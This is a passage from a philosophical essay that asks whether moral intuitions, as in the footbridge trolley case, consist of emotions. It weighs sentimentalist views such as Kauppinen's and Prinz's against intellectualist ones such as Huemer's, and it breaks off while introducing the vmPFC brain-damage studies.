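Kauppinen suspects that if some moral intuitions are intellectual, they are the ones about general principles, while those about particular cases are emotional. This concession is risky because Peter Singer, a utilitarian, has proposed something similar and concluded that we should reject the emotional ones. The convinced utilitarian on the footbridge could then say that her intellect supports her principle and that only her feelings conflict with it. Kauppinen responds that emotional seemings deserve the same initial trust as other seemings. In his 2022 chapter, however, he suggests that emotions may be better guides to goodness than to justice, since justice often requires a principled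 balancing of competing claims. If both suggestions are right, the impression that pushing is wrong is emotional and also concerns a kind of question on which emotions are less reliable.

### Why fear of a bear is not an intuition

An editor raised a different problem with Kauppinen. If emotions are seemings, why is a camper's fear of a bear not an intuition? It seems nothing like the standard examples. In one of these, people on an imaginary planet called Twin Earth use a liquid as we use water, but it has a different chemical composition. Many philosophers have the intuition that this liquid is not water.

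Kauppinen replies that seemings can consist of very different states, so we should expect them to feel different and can easily miss what they share. He adds that fear is less compelling than indignation because it does not come with an expectation that everyone share it. This is hard to believe in the camper's case. If her companion walked over to stroke the bear, she would think him a fool for not being afraid, and she would find few things more compelling at that moment than the danger.

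Kauppinen does better when he returns to the role of intuitions in argument, which is to support beliefs that matter to philosophy and that ordinary science could not establish. The camper's fear gives her some reason to believe that she is in danger, but it is not an intuition, because whether a bear is dangerous is a question for people who study bears. Horror at the push therefore counts as an intuition partly because of the kind of question it bears on. That seems harmless, though Kauppinen calls this part of his answer tentative because he has no worked-out account of which beliefs matter to philosophy.

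### Roeser, Zagzebski, Döring and Tappolet

Roeser also identifies moral intuitions with emotions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she takes a moral emotion to be both a value judgment and an affective state. Kauppinen takes it to be only an appearance, which the person may reject. So the convinced utilitarian who is horrified by the push contradicts herself on Roeser's view but not on Kauppinen's. The encyclopedia also mentions a worry that animals and young children seem to have emotions without the concepts needed for value judgments. Kauppinen allows that someone without the concept of wrongness might still have the emotion that presents an act as wrong.

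Linda Zagzebski, like Kauppinen, thinks there is more than one kind of moral thought. As he describes her view, the most basic moral judgments are emotional states in which thinking and feeling cannot be separated, and they apply concepts that are tied to feeling. A person who pities a lost child might judge in this way that the child is pitiful. Other moral judgments are beliefs further from the emotion, and some of them use more abstract terms such as "wrong". Zagzebski calls the move away from feeling "thinning", and Kauppinen notices that his 468 readings resemble it. Unlike her, he denies that intuitions are judgments at any level. On his view, pity makes the child appear pitiful, and deciding whether to believe that appearance is a further step.

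Sabine Döring comes closest to Kauppinen. She holds that emotions are "affective perceptions". In her example, which Milona quotes, someone sees a caretaker punish a toddler harshly and feels indignant. In that feeling, the punishment seems unjust to her, just as a cat seems to be on a mat to someone who sees it there. Kauppinen agrees with nearly all of this, but he does not think that the onlooker perceives the injustice. He says that to perceive something is to have an experience that the thing itself causes, and the injustice does not cause her indignation, though presumably the shouting and the child's tears do. His version also suits the footbridge case better, since there is no actual push for anyone to perceive. Citing a 2020 article by Milona and Hichem Naar, the encyclopedia suggests that the contrast may be smaller than it looks, given how much happens between the stimulation of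 our senses and our perception of an object.

Tappolet defends a perceptual theory of emotions in general, on which emotions such as fear and admiration represent values. Kauppinen disagrees only in part. He thinks an emotion can represent something as bad or offensive without representing it as morally wrong, which also requires expecting everyone to share one's blame. Others deny that emotions have evaluative content at all. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni argue that an emotion is evaluative because of the bodily attitude it involves, such as a readiness to flee. Milona (2021), in *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, takes up this objection, which starts from the demand that perceptual theorists explain what distinguishes one type of emotion, such as anger, from another, such as fear.

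Tappolet also thinks that values do not depend on our responses, so she cannot give Kauppinen's bold reply. If wrongness is independent of us, as he takes danger to be, his argument does not rule out an act seeming wrong to someone who feels nothing about it.

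## The rival view that emotions only accompany or follow intuitions

Huemer thinks that an act can seem wrong to someone who feels nothing about it. On his view, a moral intuition is an intellectual state, separate from any emotion that comes with it. Other opponents of the constitution claim argue from psychology that our minds assess an act by unconscious rules or reasoning before we feel anything.

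### Huemer on logic, stereos and Octavia

In *Moral Knowledge* (2005), a chapter of his book *Ethical Intuitionism*, Huemer takes logic as his model. If Socrates is a man and all men are inconsiderate, it follows that Socrates is inconsiderate, but not that he is a platypus. We can tell this without using our eyes, and we can't always rely on a further argument, because we would have to tell whether that argument was valid too. Huemer concludes that some things just seem true when we think about them.

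Huemer holds that ethical intuitions are the same kind of state as other intuitions and differ only in what they are about. The intuition that torture is wrong differs from an intuition about logic roughly as a belief about rain differs from a belief about snow. Huemer uses this comparison against John Mackie, who called ethical intuition "queer". If we trust intuitions about logic, Huemer says, it is arbitrary to dismiss ethical ones.

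Nobody needs to feel indignant to see that an argument about Socrates is valid, so if moral intuitions are the same kind of state as logical ones, they shouldn't need indignation either. One of Huemer's examples is that it is unjust to punish a person for a crime he did not commit. Most of us can consider this calmly and still find it obvious. Kauppinen can't set it aside as a formal intuition, since a utilitarian might deny it, so he has to say that it involves a calm passion. Hutton, in *Moral Experience*, also identifies moral experiences with emotions and argues that we can explain away apparent examples of moral experience without emotion.

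The online review *Book Review Ethical Intuitionism* quotes a further argument from Huemer about the strength of our feelings. He feels more strongly about somebody stealing his stereo than about Nero's execution of Octavia in 62 AD, about which he has "little if any feeling", but he is quite certain that the execution was far more wrong. He also imagines a man who thinks abortion is probably wrong, isn't confident about it, and believes that if it is wrong, it is very seriously wrong. The man's judgment has both a degree of confidence and a degree of seriousness, whereas a feeling about abortion seems to have only a degree of intensity.

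Huemer aims these examples at emotivists, who think that moral words merely express feelings. Kauppinen can reply that Huemer's verdict on Nero is a belief, and that beliefs need not match feelings. But the execution also immediately *seems* worse than the theft. A sentimentalist might point out that a distant mountain can look bigger than a nearby house even though it takes up less of the view. Perhaps a faint horror can likewise present a wrong as great. If so, the sentimentalist must explain what, other than the intensity of the horror, makes the wrong seem great.

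Sentimentalists have a good answer to another of Huemer's cases, a variant of the switch case in which the side track is empty and ends in a pile of sand that will stop the trolley safely. Everyone agrees that you should turn the trolley, and we are surer of this than when a man is on the side track, even though the sand case is presumably less upsetting. Sentimentalists can reply that an intuition can be clear because no emotion opposes it. In the sand case, we feel concern for the five without the horror at killing a man that opposes it in the original case.

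An intellectualist can explain why emotions usually come with moral intuitions by saying that wrongdoing tends to upset people who recognise it, and upsets them more when it affects them. This would explain why the theft of his own stereo could upset Huemer more than Octavia's death nearly two thousand years ago. The intellectualist can still accept that emotions sometimes influence intuitions. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) discusses the charge that this influence is undue, and recommends favouring abstract, formal intuitions, which he thinks are often less open to such criticism.

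One can also accept Huemer's comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. Loev (2022), in *Affectivism about intuitions*, argues that all intuitions are emotional experiences, even those about geometry. He says they are typically mild and classes them as epistemic feelings, like certainty and doubt. But the intuition that torture is wrong would then presumably be something like a feeling of certainty, which is very different from the indignation and horror that Prinz and Kauppinen have in mind.

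### The argument from order

Suppose a car door swings open and knocks a cyclist off her bike. A bystander who thinks that the wind caught the door will feel sorry for her. If he learns that the driver watched her in the mirror and shoved the door into her path, he will be indignant. To be indignant, then, he must already have registered who did what to whom, and whether it was on purpose. Opponents of the constitution claim can argue from this as follows:

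1. A person is indignant at an act only if she already takes it to be something like a deliberate injury without a good excuse.
2. To take an act that way is to assess it morally.
3. An assessment that comes before her indignation cannot consist of it.
4. So her initial moral assessment does not consist of indignation.

Some philosophers hold the more general "content-priority view" that we must be aware of something's value before we can respond to it emotionally. According to Mueller (2021), Jonathan Mitchell objected that every existing account of this earlier awareness has problems. Mueller replies that cognitivists about emotion need the view, and that Mitchell is wrong about its main motivation.

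It is reasonable to put Mitchell's challenge to anyone who uses the argument from order. If the earlier awareness is a belief, it is hard to see how a nervous passenger can fear a flight that she believes is safe. If it is a feeling, the constitution claim may be true of that feeling. Huemer could say that it is an intellectual seeming, but he would then be assuming that there are intellectual moral seemings, which the argument from order was supposed to give us a reason to believe.

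The second premise is the weakest. The bystander learns that the driver saw the cyclist, pushed the door and meant to hurt her. A police officer could write all this down without taking a view on whether it was wrong. Sentimentalists can therefore say that the bystander first grasps the non-moral facts, and that the indignation then presents the act as wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Hume allowed for this. He thought that the final verdict depends on sentiment, but that "it is often necessary, we find, that much reasoning should precede". Prinz's onlooker also has to recognise the act as stealing before she gets angry.

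Sometimes the earlier thought does look moral. If a woman resents a colleague for taking more than his fair share of the credit, she seems to have applied the idea of fairness already. A sentimentalist can try to describe what she noticed in other terms, such as that he did a third of the work and put only his own name on it, though this may not always succeed. But if her resentment rests on a prior belief about fairness, it isn't an intuition in the relevant sense, because an intuition does not depend on inference from other beliefs. The argument from order shows only that some indignation follows a moral judgment, which sentimentalists can accept.

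### Unconscious rules and unconscious inference

To show more than this, opponents need evidence that our minds work out both what happened and whether it was wrong before emotion plays any part. The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser have proposed theories of this sort. They compare moral judgment to grammar. A native speaker can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if she can't state the rule it breaks.

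On Mikhail's account, a reader of the footbridge case doesn't need to feel anything to judge it. She unconsciously works out the structure of the act, including what the agent intends, what he causes, and which effects are means and which are side effects. She then applies rules that resemble legal ones. One forbids battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent. Another, the principle of double effect, can permit harm that is a side effect of bringing about a greater good. So the rules forbid pushing the heavy man, which is battery used as a means, and permit turning the trolley.

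Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* cites Mikhail, and Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser, for the possibility that emotion motivates later behaviour without helping to produce the moral judgment. On this view, the rules produce the reader's judgment that pushing is wrong, and her horror stops her from pushing. This is compatible with Hume's claim that reason alone doesn't move us, since the rules only classify the act.

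Some evidence suggests that people can judge an act from its structure alone. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* describes readers who learn that a man "intentionally gished the little girl, who cried". "Gish" is not a word, so they don't know what he did, but they automatically judge that it was immoral. They are apparently responding to an intentional agent acting on a vulnerable victim. However, most people also feel for a crying child and are angry with whoever made her cry, so sentimentalists would predict the same verdict.

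Unconscious rules would also explain why people often can't justify their verdicts. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people condemned a story of supposedly harmless sibling incest but struggled to say why, which he took as a sign that gut feelings drive moral judgment. Someone who follows a rule without being able to state it would struggle in the same way. The people Haidt questioned may also have had a good reason they couldn't put into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Peter Railton's point that sibling incest carries a serious risk of emotional harm, even if none occurs in the story.

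Joshua May (2018) claims that quick moral judgments usually come from reasoning, much of it automatic and unconscious. He relies on studies in which people's verdicts vary with whether the agent acted intentionally or used personal force, and with how involved the agent was in causing the harm. May thinks we rapidly infer an act's moral status from such features, using general principles about which features matter. Emotion can help or hinder this process, but he denies that it has a leading role, partly because experimenters who induce disgust with bad smells have changed verdicts only slightly. Pölzler similarly concludes that moral judgments and emotions are associated, but less intimately than many have claimed.

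These studies show that people's verdicts depend on features such as intention, but they do not show that people reason from those features to the verdict. The bystander's anger at the driver depends on intention too. He might infer that the act was wrong and then get angry, or he might notice the intention and get angry, and the anger could then make the act seem wrong. Either way, his verdict would change if he learned that the wind had blown the door open.

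May's account is also hard to combine with Huemer's. If the push seems wrong because the reader unconsciously infers that it is wrong from her beliefs, her impression is not an intuition by Huemer's definition. Huemer considers a similar worry, that intuitions may come from beliefs we already hold, and replies that intuitions often conflict with our moral theories or go beyond them. Hardly anyone has a theory, before hearing the cases, that explains why a surgeon may not cut up one patient to save five while a bystander may turn a trolley onto one man. May can say that people hold the relevant principles without being aware of them. Huemer would do better to say that the unconscious process isn't inference from beliefs. Our visual system uses small differences between the images in our two eyes to estimate distance, but we don't have beliefs about those images. Mikhail's rules might work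 similarly.

### Is it a coincidence that we condemn what angers us?

Sentimentalists have a reply to May that does not depend on experiments with bad smells. Apes get angry at many of the same sorts of things that people condemn, presumably without making moral judgments. We should expect this match if our condemnation comes from emotions like theirs, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it would be merely a coincidence if our condemnation came from reason.

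A rationalist can explain the match by saying that anger and moral reasoning respond to the same things, without either having to cause the other. Being attacked is bad for apes and for people, so it is not surprising that natural selection favoured animals that resist attack, or that people who think about how to live together decide to forbid it. Saying only that moral judgments make people angry would not explain the apes' anger.

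This explanation works well for assault and murder but less well for personal force. If people condemn killing a man with a shove more than killing him in the same way with a lever, greater horror at the shove could easily explain the difference, but it is hard to see how reasoning would. May could reply that people's unconscious principles need not be ones they would defend on reflection. That is possible, but it suggests that the principles simply reflect what horrifies us.

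Even if this sentimentalist argument succeeds, it supports only the claim that emotions explain which acts we condemn. Nichols can accept that claim and still deny that a moral judgment contains any emotion.

### What the timing of emotion could show

The accounts differ over when the emotion starts. If the push's seeming wrong consists of horror, the push cannot seem wrong before the horror begins, but it can if unconscious rules produce the impression and the horror follows. So if acts reliably seemed wrong to people before they felt any emotion, those intuitions could not consist of emotion. If the emotion began at the same time or slightly earlier, that would count against the view that it merely follows, but the emotion might still cause the intuition without being part of it.

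*Transgressions and expressions* bears on the question indirectly. The study recorded people's facial muscle activity in response to statements about good and bad behaviour. Purity violations produced the most facial disgust, followed by unfairness, while harm produced expressions of anger. Stronger expressions predicted more extreme moral judgments of the behaviour afterwards.

The expressions came before the stated judgments, but this doesn't show that the emotion came before the impression that the act was wrong. An act can seem wrong to someone well before she reports a judgment, and her scowl may express an impression she already has. To test the order, researchers would have to determine when the impression itself occurred.

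Researchers could compare how quickly people can say whether an act was intentional, whether it was wrong, and whether it makes them angry. If people could answer the question about wrongness sooner than the one about anger, this would be some evidence for Mikhail and May, but not conclusive evidence, because noticing that one is angry may take longer than becoming angry. Bodily measures don't rely on introspection, but some are slow. Sweating, for instance, typically begins a second or more after whatever provokes it. A late bodily change would be more of a problem for Prinz's view that emotions are perceptions of such changes, unless the brain can mimic the change before it happens.

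Kauppinen's modest reply allows that some moral intuitions are intellectual, so he could accept a clear result against him in some cases. If the push seemed wrong to a reader half a second before she felt horror, her horror might still be another way the push appeared wrong to her, provided that a feeling can present an act as wrong.

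## Whether a feeling can have moral content

Anyone who thinks a feeling can present an act as wrong faces a dilemma. Suppose Tom tells his friend Karl in confidence that he takes medication for depression. Karl wants Tom's job, so he tells their manager. Their colleague Nina finds out and is indignant. If her indignation contains an appraisal that Karl has wronged Tom, that appraisal may be her intuition, and the feeling may not be part of it. But if her indignation is only a bodily feeling, such as a hot face and a pounding heart, it doesn't seem able to present Karl as having wronged anybody.

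Whether sentimentalists can escape this dilemma depends on what emotions are. An intuition is a way things seem to someone, so Nina's indignation can be an intuition only if it can be accurate or mistaken about what Karl did. It must also be the state in which Karl's act seems wrong to her, not just a result of that state.

### Emotions as awareness of the body

The psychologist William James thought that we feel sorry because we cry, the reverse of what common sense assumes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) explains, he held that perceiving a danger directly causes changes in the body, and that fear is our awareness of those changes. On this theory, the news about Karl makes Nina's heart pound and her jaw tighten, and her indignation is her awareness of these changes.

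On James's theory, her indignation could be mistaken about what her heart is doing but not about Karl. This is hard to accept. We would call her indignation misplaced if we learned that Tom had asked Karl to tell the manager because Tom could not face doing it himself. She can also defend her indignation by describing what Karl did, whereas nobody can give reasons for the taste of chocolate. If her indignation is not about Karl, it cannot be what it is for his act to seem wrong to her, so on James's theory it is not an intuition.

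Some recent philosophers accept that emotions are not about anything. Whiting and Goldstein hold that what we call indignation at Karl is a feeling without an object, combined with a thought about Karl that causes it. On this view, the moral intuition would have to be the thought. The encyclopedia's objection is that when most researchers introspect, their emotions seem to have objects. This objection is fairly weak, because introspection might fail to separate a feeling from a thought that always comes with it.

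### Emotions as judgments

In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers such as Anthony Kenny drew the opposite lesson from the fact that emotions can be misplaced. Indignation is appropriate only if its object has a certain property, and they thought a mere feeling could not be connected to a property in this way. They concluded that an emotion must be or involve an evaluation. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum later identified emotions with judgments. On the usual reading of their view, Nina's indignation is her judgment that Karl wronged Tom.

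This judgment is true or false, and it clearly has moral content. But recalcitrant emotions, which persist despite a contrary belief, are a problem for the view that emotions are judgments. Suppose Nina learns that Tom did ask Karl to speak to the manager. She now believes that Karl did nothing wrong, but she still feels indignant whenever he walks in. If her indignation is a judgment, she judges both that he wronged Tom and that he didn't.

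Bennett Helm and others object that this attributes the wrong kind of irrationality to Nina. Something is wrong with her state of mind, but she is not like a person who insists that a shop is both open and shut. Kauppinen suggests that her state of mind is fragile because her emotion draws her toward a belief that contradicts one she holds, leaving her "one nod away from believing a contradiction".

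Defenders of the judgment theory have replied by explaining what sort of judgment they mean. Solomon wrote that emotional judgments contain a desire, which is how they move us to act. Nussbaum holds that they can consist in accepting how the world seems without putting it into words, so infants and animals can make them, and a person can hold one alongside a contrary judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this stretches the word "judgment" until the theory becomes trivial. The broader meaning also removes what made the theory distinctive, because a judgment that Nina can make while believing the opposite sounds very much like a seeming. We would then need to ask again whether her feeling is any part of how things seem to her.

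Other philosophers keep the ordinary notion of judgment and hold that an emotion combines a judgment with desires and feelings. On that view, Nina's indignation has moral content only because one of its parts is a moral judgment. Huemer could agree, and point out that the feeling does not help make Karl's act seem wrong.

### Appraisals as causes of emotion

Psychologists who study appraisal have mostly asked what causes emotions. The same news makes one colleague indignant and leaves another cold, so the cause can't be the news alone. It must also depend on how each of them evaluates it. Magda Arnold, who introduced the notion of appraisal in 1960, thought that people assess events as good or bad, as present or absent, and as easy or hard to attain or avoid. Richard Lazarus later proposed six dimensions, which might apply to Nina as follows:

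- Goal relevance: does this matter to anything she cares about? It does, because she wants to be able to trust her colleagues.
- Goal congruence: does it help or hinder what she wants? It hinders it.
- Type of ego-involvement: which of her values or commitments does it touch? It touches her moral values.
- Blame or credit: who is responsible? Karl is.
- Coping potential: can she do anything about it? She could complain to the manager.
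- Future expectancy: does she expect things to improve? She may think that Karl will do it again.

According to Pineda (2012), Lazarus held that each type of emotion has its own "core relational theme", which summarises the results of appraisal on all the dimensions. The theme for fear is "facing a danger". Klaus Scherer and his colleagues divide appraisal more finely, into sixteen checks on an event's relevance, consequences and normative significance, and on the person's ability to cope. The normative checks would presumably include one on whether Karl broke a moral rule.

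An appraisal can be accurate or mistaken. Nina might be wrong that Karl told the manager, and her resulting indignation would then be misplaced. But if an appraisal that Karl is morally to blame causes her indignation, an opponent of the constitution claim can say that the appraisal is her intuition and that the emotion merely follows. Lazarus's view that the appraisal is part of the emotion as well as its cause doesn't do much to answer this objection, because the moral content would still belong to the appraisal.

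Sentimentalists have two reasonable replies. One is that an intuition is a conscious experience, while much appraisal is quick and unconscious. If Nina is not aware of any verdict on Karl until she feels indignant, her unconscious appraisal may explain her intuition but is not the intuition itself.

The other reply is that psychologists have not shown that an appraisal always comes before an emotion. Much of the evidence comes from people's reports of their own emotions, and critics have argued that these reports reflect what people think makes an emotion appropriate, not what caused it. Parkinson also argues that emotions can be caused in other ways. He warns that researchers who assume appraisal causes every emotion must define either appraisal too broadly or emotion too narrowly.

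### Prinz's embodied appraisals

Prinz tries to explain how bodily feelings can have content without an added judgment. He agrees with James that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, but he applies Dretske's idea that a state represents what it has the function of detecting. A smoke alarm contains no description of smoke, but its makers designed it to detect smoke, so it gives a false alarm when steam sets it off. Prinz thinks that grief similarly has the function of responding to losses, and that anger has the function of responding to offences. He calls such states embodied appraisals.

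On this theory, Nina's indignation is accurate if Karl committed an offence and mistaken if he did not. The theory also allows for recalcitrance, since her indignation can outlast her belief that Karl did something wrong, just as the alarm can keep sounding when everyone in the house knows about the shower.

It is less clear whether Karl's act would seem wrong to Nina. Suppose a woman's earrings give her a rash whose function is to respond to nickel. On a theory like Prinz's, the rash might represent nickel, but the earrings would not seem to her to contain nickel unless she knew what the rash meant. Prinz has to explain why a pounding heart is different. If the explanation is that Nina understands what her pounding heart indicates, her intuition would seem to depend on that understanding as well as on the feeling.

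It is also hard to say exactly what anger has the function of responding to. Natural selection might have favoured anger because it deterred people from exploiting our ancestors, but that would not settle whether anger represents offences, wrongs or mere obstacles. Yao raised a similar difficulty for D'Arms and Jacobson. Prinz does not need anger to represent wrongness, since in his moral theory an episode of anger counts as moral because of the lasting sentiment it comes from. But that makes it harder to see how Nina's anger alone could present Karl's act to her as wrong.

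*Emotions, appraisals and embodied appraisals* raises further concerns about Prinz's theory and proposes an alternative in which people appraise events along several dimensions. This is meant to accommodate the arguments that led Prinz to James's theory without requiring that emotions follow bodily changes.

### Does each emotion have its own bodily pattern?

If an emotion is a perception of the body, we would expect different emotions to involve different bodily changes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Gut Reactions* quotes Prinz as writing that every emotion has "a distinctive bodily profile". The physiologist Walter Cannon objected to James in 1929 that fear and anger produce the same changes in our internal organs, so we can't tell them apart by those changes.

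Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* by combining 195 laboratory studies in which researchers aroused an emotion in healthy adults and measured responses such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and sweating. The studies covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, along with neutral states. From them the team extracted 739 effect sizes, which are standardised measures of how much a response changed.

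Averaged over the studies, 59.4% of the bodily measures increased during emotion, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses also varied a good deal within each emotion. For 54% of the averages, chance could not explain a moderate to substantial part of the variation between results. The method of arousing the emotion, such as showing a film or asking people to imagine something, explained little of this variation.

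In some single experiments, researchers have used pattern-classification software to identify people's emotions from several bodily measures at once. But Siegel and colleagues point out that two such experiments found different patterns, even though they used the same films and music. Quigley and Barrett (2014), in *Is there consistency and specificity of autonomic changes during emotional episodes?*, had already concluded from earlier reviews that there was minimal evidence of consistent and specific responses across studies.

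This is good evidence against a simple version of James's theory, with some reservations. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a senior author on both papers, defends a rival theory in which instances of anger need not share a bodily pattern. Robert Levenson has suggested that laboratory methods may arouse emotions too weakly for the patterns to appear. The 2018 analysis also left out facial muscles and the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question of bodily signatures is unsettled.

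None of the studies was designed to separate moral emotions from others, and an attempt to do so seems unlikely to succeed. Siegel and colleagues open with examples of anger, including anger at an unfaithful partner and at an overcooked piece of fish. Most people would think the partner had done something morally wrong, but few would say that of the cook. If heart rate and sweating do not reliably distinguish anger from fear, they are unlikely to distinguish Nina's indignation at Karl from her annoyance about a bad lunch.

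Prinz can reply that two emotions may involve the same bodily changes and still differ in function. But if a house alarm makes the same noise for smoke and for burglars, someone who hears it can't tell which set it off without looking for smoke. Similarly, if Nina's pounding heart feels the same in fear and in anger, something else must make it a response to an offence, such as her recognising what Karl did. An opponent will then say that this recognition gives the emotion its content.

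### Feeling towards something

Peter Goldie denied that the feelings involved in emotion are merely bodily. He said that someone afraid of slipping on ice has a "feeling towards" the ice as dangerous. He did not think we could divide this into a bodily sensation and an unemotional thought about the ice. On his view, Nina thinks of Karl's act with feeling, and her feeling is directed at the act rather than at her own pulse.

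Uriah Kriegel supports this with the example of his grandfather's death. He says he experienced the loss itself, so his grief did not consist of bodily sensations plus an unemotional appreciation of the loss. Kauppinen adds that someone who represented the death as a loss without feeling grief would be like a colour-blind person who believes something is red.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson defend a more general thesis, called phenomenal intentionality, that an experience can be about something because of what it is like to have it. Part of what it is like to see a red apple is that the colour seems to belong to an object separate from the experience. The experience is therefore accurate only if there is such an object and it is red. If Nina's indignation works the same way, part of what it is like for her to be indignant is that Karl's act appears to call for anger.

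On this view, her indignation can be accurate or mistaken, and it is also an experience in which the act seems a certain way to her. It can therefore serve as an intuition without being a judgment, so she can still feel it when she believes that Karl did nothing wrong.

Helm thinks that such views understate what is wrong with recalcitrant emotions by treating them like visual illusions. Suppose somebody is terrified on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon while judging that it is safe. Her fear, he says, is a feeling that the platform deserves attention and action, and this feeling is a kind of passive assent that conflicts with her judgment. If he is right, Nina's lingering indignation commits her to something about Karl that she rejects. That may be true, but it would make emotions less like intuitions, because a person to whom something merely seems true has not yet assented to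 it.

More seriously, these arguments may not show that *emotional* feeling carries moral content. Kriegel's example counts against dividing grief into sensations and an unconscious appreciation of loss, but an intellectualist can say that the appreciation is conscious. Thinking that Karl betrayed his friend may have its own felt character, as suddenly understanding a proof does, and that character may make the act seem wrong even if Nina's anger doesn't. Horgan and Tienson's thesis doesn't help decide whether the thought or the anger makes the act seem wrong, since felt character can carry content on either view.

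Sentimentalists also need to explain how a feeling of offence can present an act as morally wrong. Kauppinen relies on Nina's expectation that everyone share her anger, which shows in her anger at anybody who doesn't. He allows other feelings to contribute, and says that delight at a torturer's punishment can be part of an experience that presents torture as wrong.

This works well if a colleague has just shrugged and said that Karl was only being ambitious, because Nina may then feel angry at the colleague too. But if she is alone when she reads about the betrayal in an email, she may have no one else to be angry at. She is still disposed to be angry with people who shrug it off, but a disposition doesn't feel like anything until something triggers it. Kauppinen could say that she faintly imagines their reaction, or that her anger at Karl feels different when she expects others to share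 it. Otherwise the moral content of her intuition would not come from what she feels.

### Deonna and Teroni's attitudinal theory

Deonna and Teroni think an emotion is evaluative because of the bodily attitude it involves, not because wrongness or offence is part of its content. *Emotions and Their Correctness Conditions* (Deonna and Teroni 2022) starts by comparing emotion with belief. A belief that there is beer in the fridge is correct only if it is true that there is beer in the fridge, but the belief is about beer and the fridge, not truth. We assess it for truth because of the attitude involved, since believing something includes relying on it in deliberation and responding to evidence for and against it.

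Some philosophers argue that anger at an insult represents what the other person said or did, not its offensiveness. The anger is correct only if the insult was offensive, but they say this is because of how the angry person engages with it, with active hostility and close attention. Other emotions involve different kinds of engagement. A frightened person attends to a predator in order to avoid it, and a disgusted person attends to rotting meat in order not to touch it.

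Hostility by itself, like a brute urge, can't be correct or incorrect. Deonna and Teroni therefore add that emotions are sensitive to evidence. Nina's hostility towards Karl counts as treating his act as an offence because it would normally weaken if she learned that Tom had asked Karl to do it. They admit that this is an empirical claim. If psychologists found that people in some cultures became hostile only for strategic reasons, unconnected with offence, that would threaten their theory.

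So on this theory, Nina's indignation can be correct or incorrect, but it can't easily be an intuition, because it doesn't present Karl's act as having any moral property. Her indignation doesn't give her evidence that the act was offensive, just as believing there is beer in the fridge doesn't give her further evidence that there is. Deonna and Teroni accept that we must already be aware of a value before we react to it emotionally. They conclude that emotions pass on whatever justification this earlier awareness provides and are not an independent source of it.

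Deonna and Teroni consider three accounts of the earlier awareness. On the first, Nina applies the concept of an offence to Karl's act, though infants and animals seem to get angry without such concepts. On the second, offensive acts share a recognisable "look". They compare this idea with Huemer's intuitionism and do not find it very promising. On either of these accounts, Nina's intuition would come before her anger.

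On the remaining account, she is aware only of the facts that make the act offensive, such as that Karl repeated a secret to get his friend's job. Sentimentalists should prefer this account because someone can know those facts without the act seeming wrong to her. Her indignation could then be her first moral response. But on the attitudinal theory, it would still be a response to how things appear, not an appearance itself. Sentimentalists would therefore have to add that treating an act as an offence is one way for it to seem offensive.

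Even that addition would not quite give them a moral intuition. Deonna and Teroni trace only broad families of values to emotional attitudes. On their view, hostility explains anger's connection to offence in general, but other factors distinguish the unjust from the merely irritating. One of these other factors would then make Nina's indignation moral.

Rossi and Tappolet (2020), in *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?*, argue that Deonna and Teroni have not shown that formal objects are absent from the content of emotions, and that their theory faces a dilemma of its own. Rossi and Tappolet take this as indirect support for the perceptual theory. Deonna and Teroni reply to one of Rossi and Tappolet's charges, which is that the appeal to evidence confuses whether an emotion is justified with whether it is correct. A belief can respond to evidence and still be false, and Nina's anger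 can likewise respond to good evidence about Karl and still be incorrect.

### Which theories leave the constitution claim standing

Goldie's view is the most favourable to the constitution claim, because it holds that the feeling itself presents Karl's act in a certain light. Prinz's theory is compatible with the claim if an act can seem wrong to someone merely because her body responds to it in a way that has the right function. James's theory rules out the claim that intuitions are emotions, because it implies that emotions do not represent anything about Karl. It is compatible only with a version of the claim about moral *judgments*, namely that they consist of feelings and do not represent anything as wrong.

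On Solomon and Nussbaum's theory, indignation would be a moral judgment, so a version of the claim would be true. Huemer would have little reason to object to that version, because what they call an emotion would be close to what he calls an intellectual state, except that he thinks such a state falls short of belief. Appraisal theories are compatible with the claim only if the appraisal that precedes the emotion is unconscious or non-moral. The attitudinal theory counts against the claim.

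Philosophers and psychologists are not close to agreeing on one of these theories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the question of what emotions are as highly controversial. In *Introduction to Volume I*, Scarantino presents a recent guide to emotion theory to which 101 theorists contributed, and promises "a wealth of theoretical options".

The most defensible version of the claim is probably that a moral intuition consists partly of an emotion. Nina's anger may present Karl's act as offensive, while something else, such as her expectation that others share her anger, makes the act seem morally wrong. An intellectualist will reply that this other element could make the act seem wrong without any anger. To find out who is right, it would help to know how acts seem to people who feel much less anger, guilt or sympathy than Nina does.

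## Moral judgment after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Some adults lose much of their capacity for guilt, sympathy and embarrassment after a tumour, a burst artery or a head injury damages the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the front of the brain. They usually keep their intelligence and their knowledge of moral rules. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) describes a well-known patient, EVR, who could spend hours comparing restaurants by menu and seating plan without choosing one. He also ignored warnings from family and friends, invested all his savings with a man of doubtful reputation, and went bankrupt.

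If moral intuitions consist of emotions, pushing the man off the footbridge should seem less wrong to people with brain damage like EVR's than to others. Their verdicts might not change, though, because they could still accept a rule against killing. Unchanged verdicts would fit Kauppinen's view better than Prinz's.

### What six patients said they would do

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared six patients who had vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. All six patients had suffered the damage as adults. Interviews and reports from relatives indicated that five of them had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and that the sixth had milder losses. Pictures of disasters and mutilations also produced abnormally weak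 skin-conductance responses in all six. (These are small changes in sweating that indicate arousal.)

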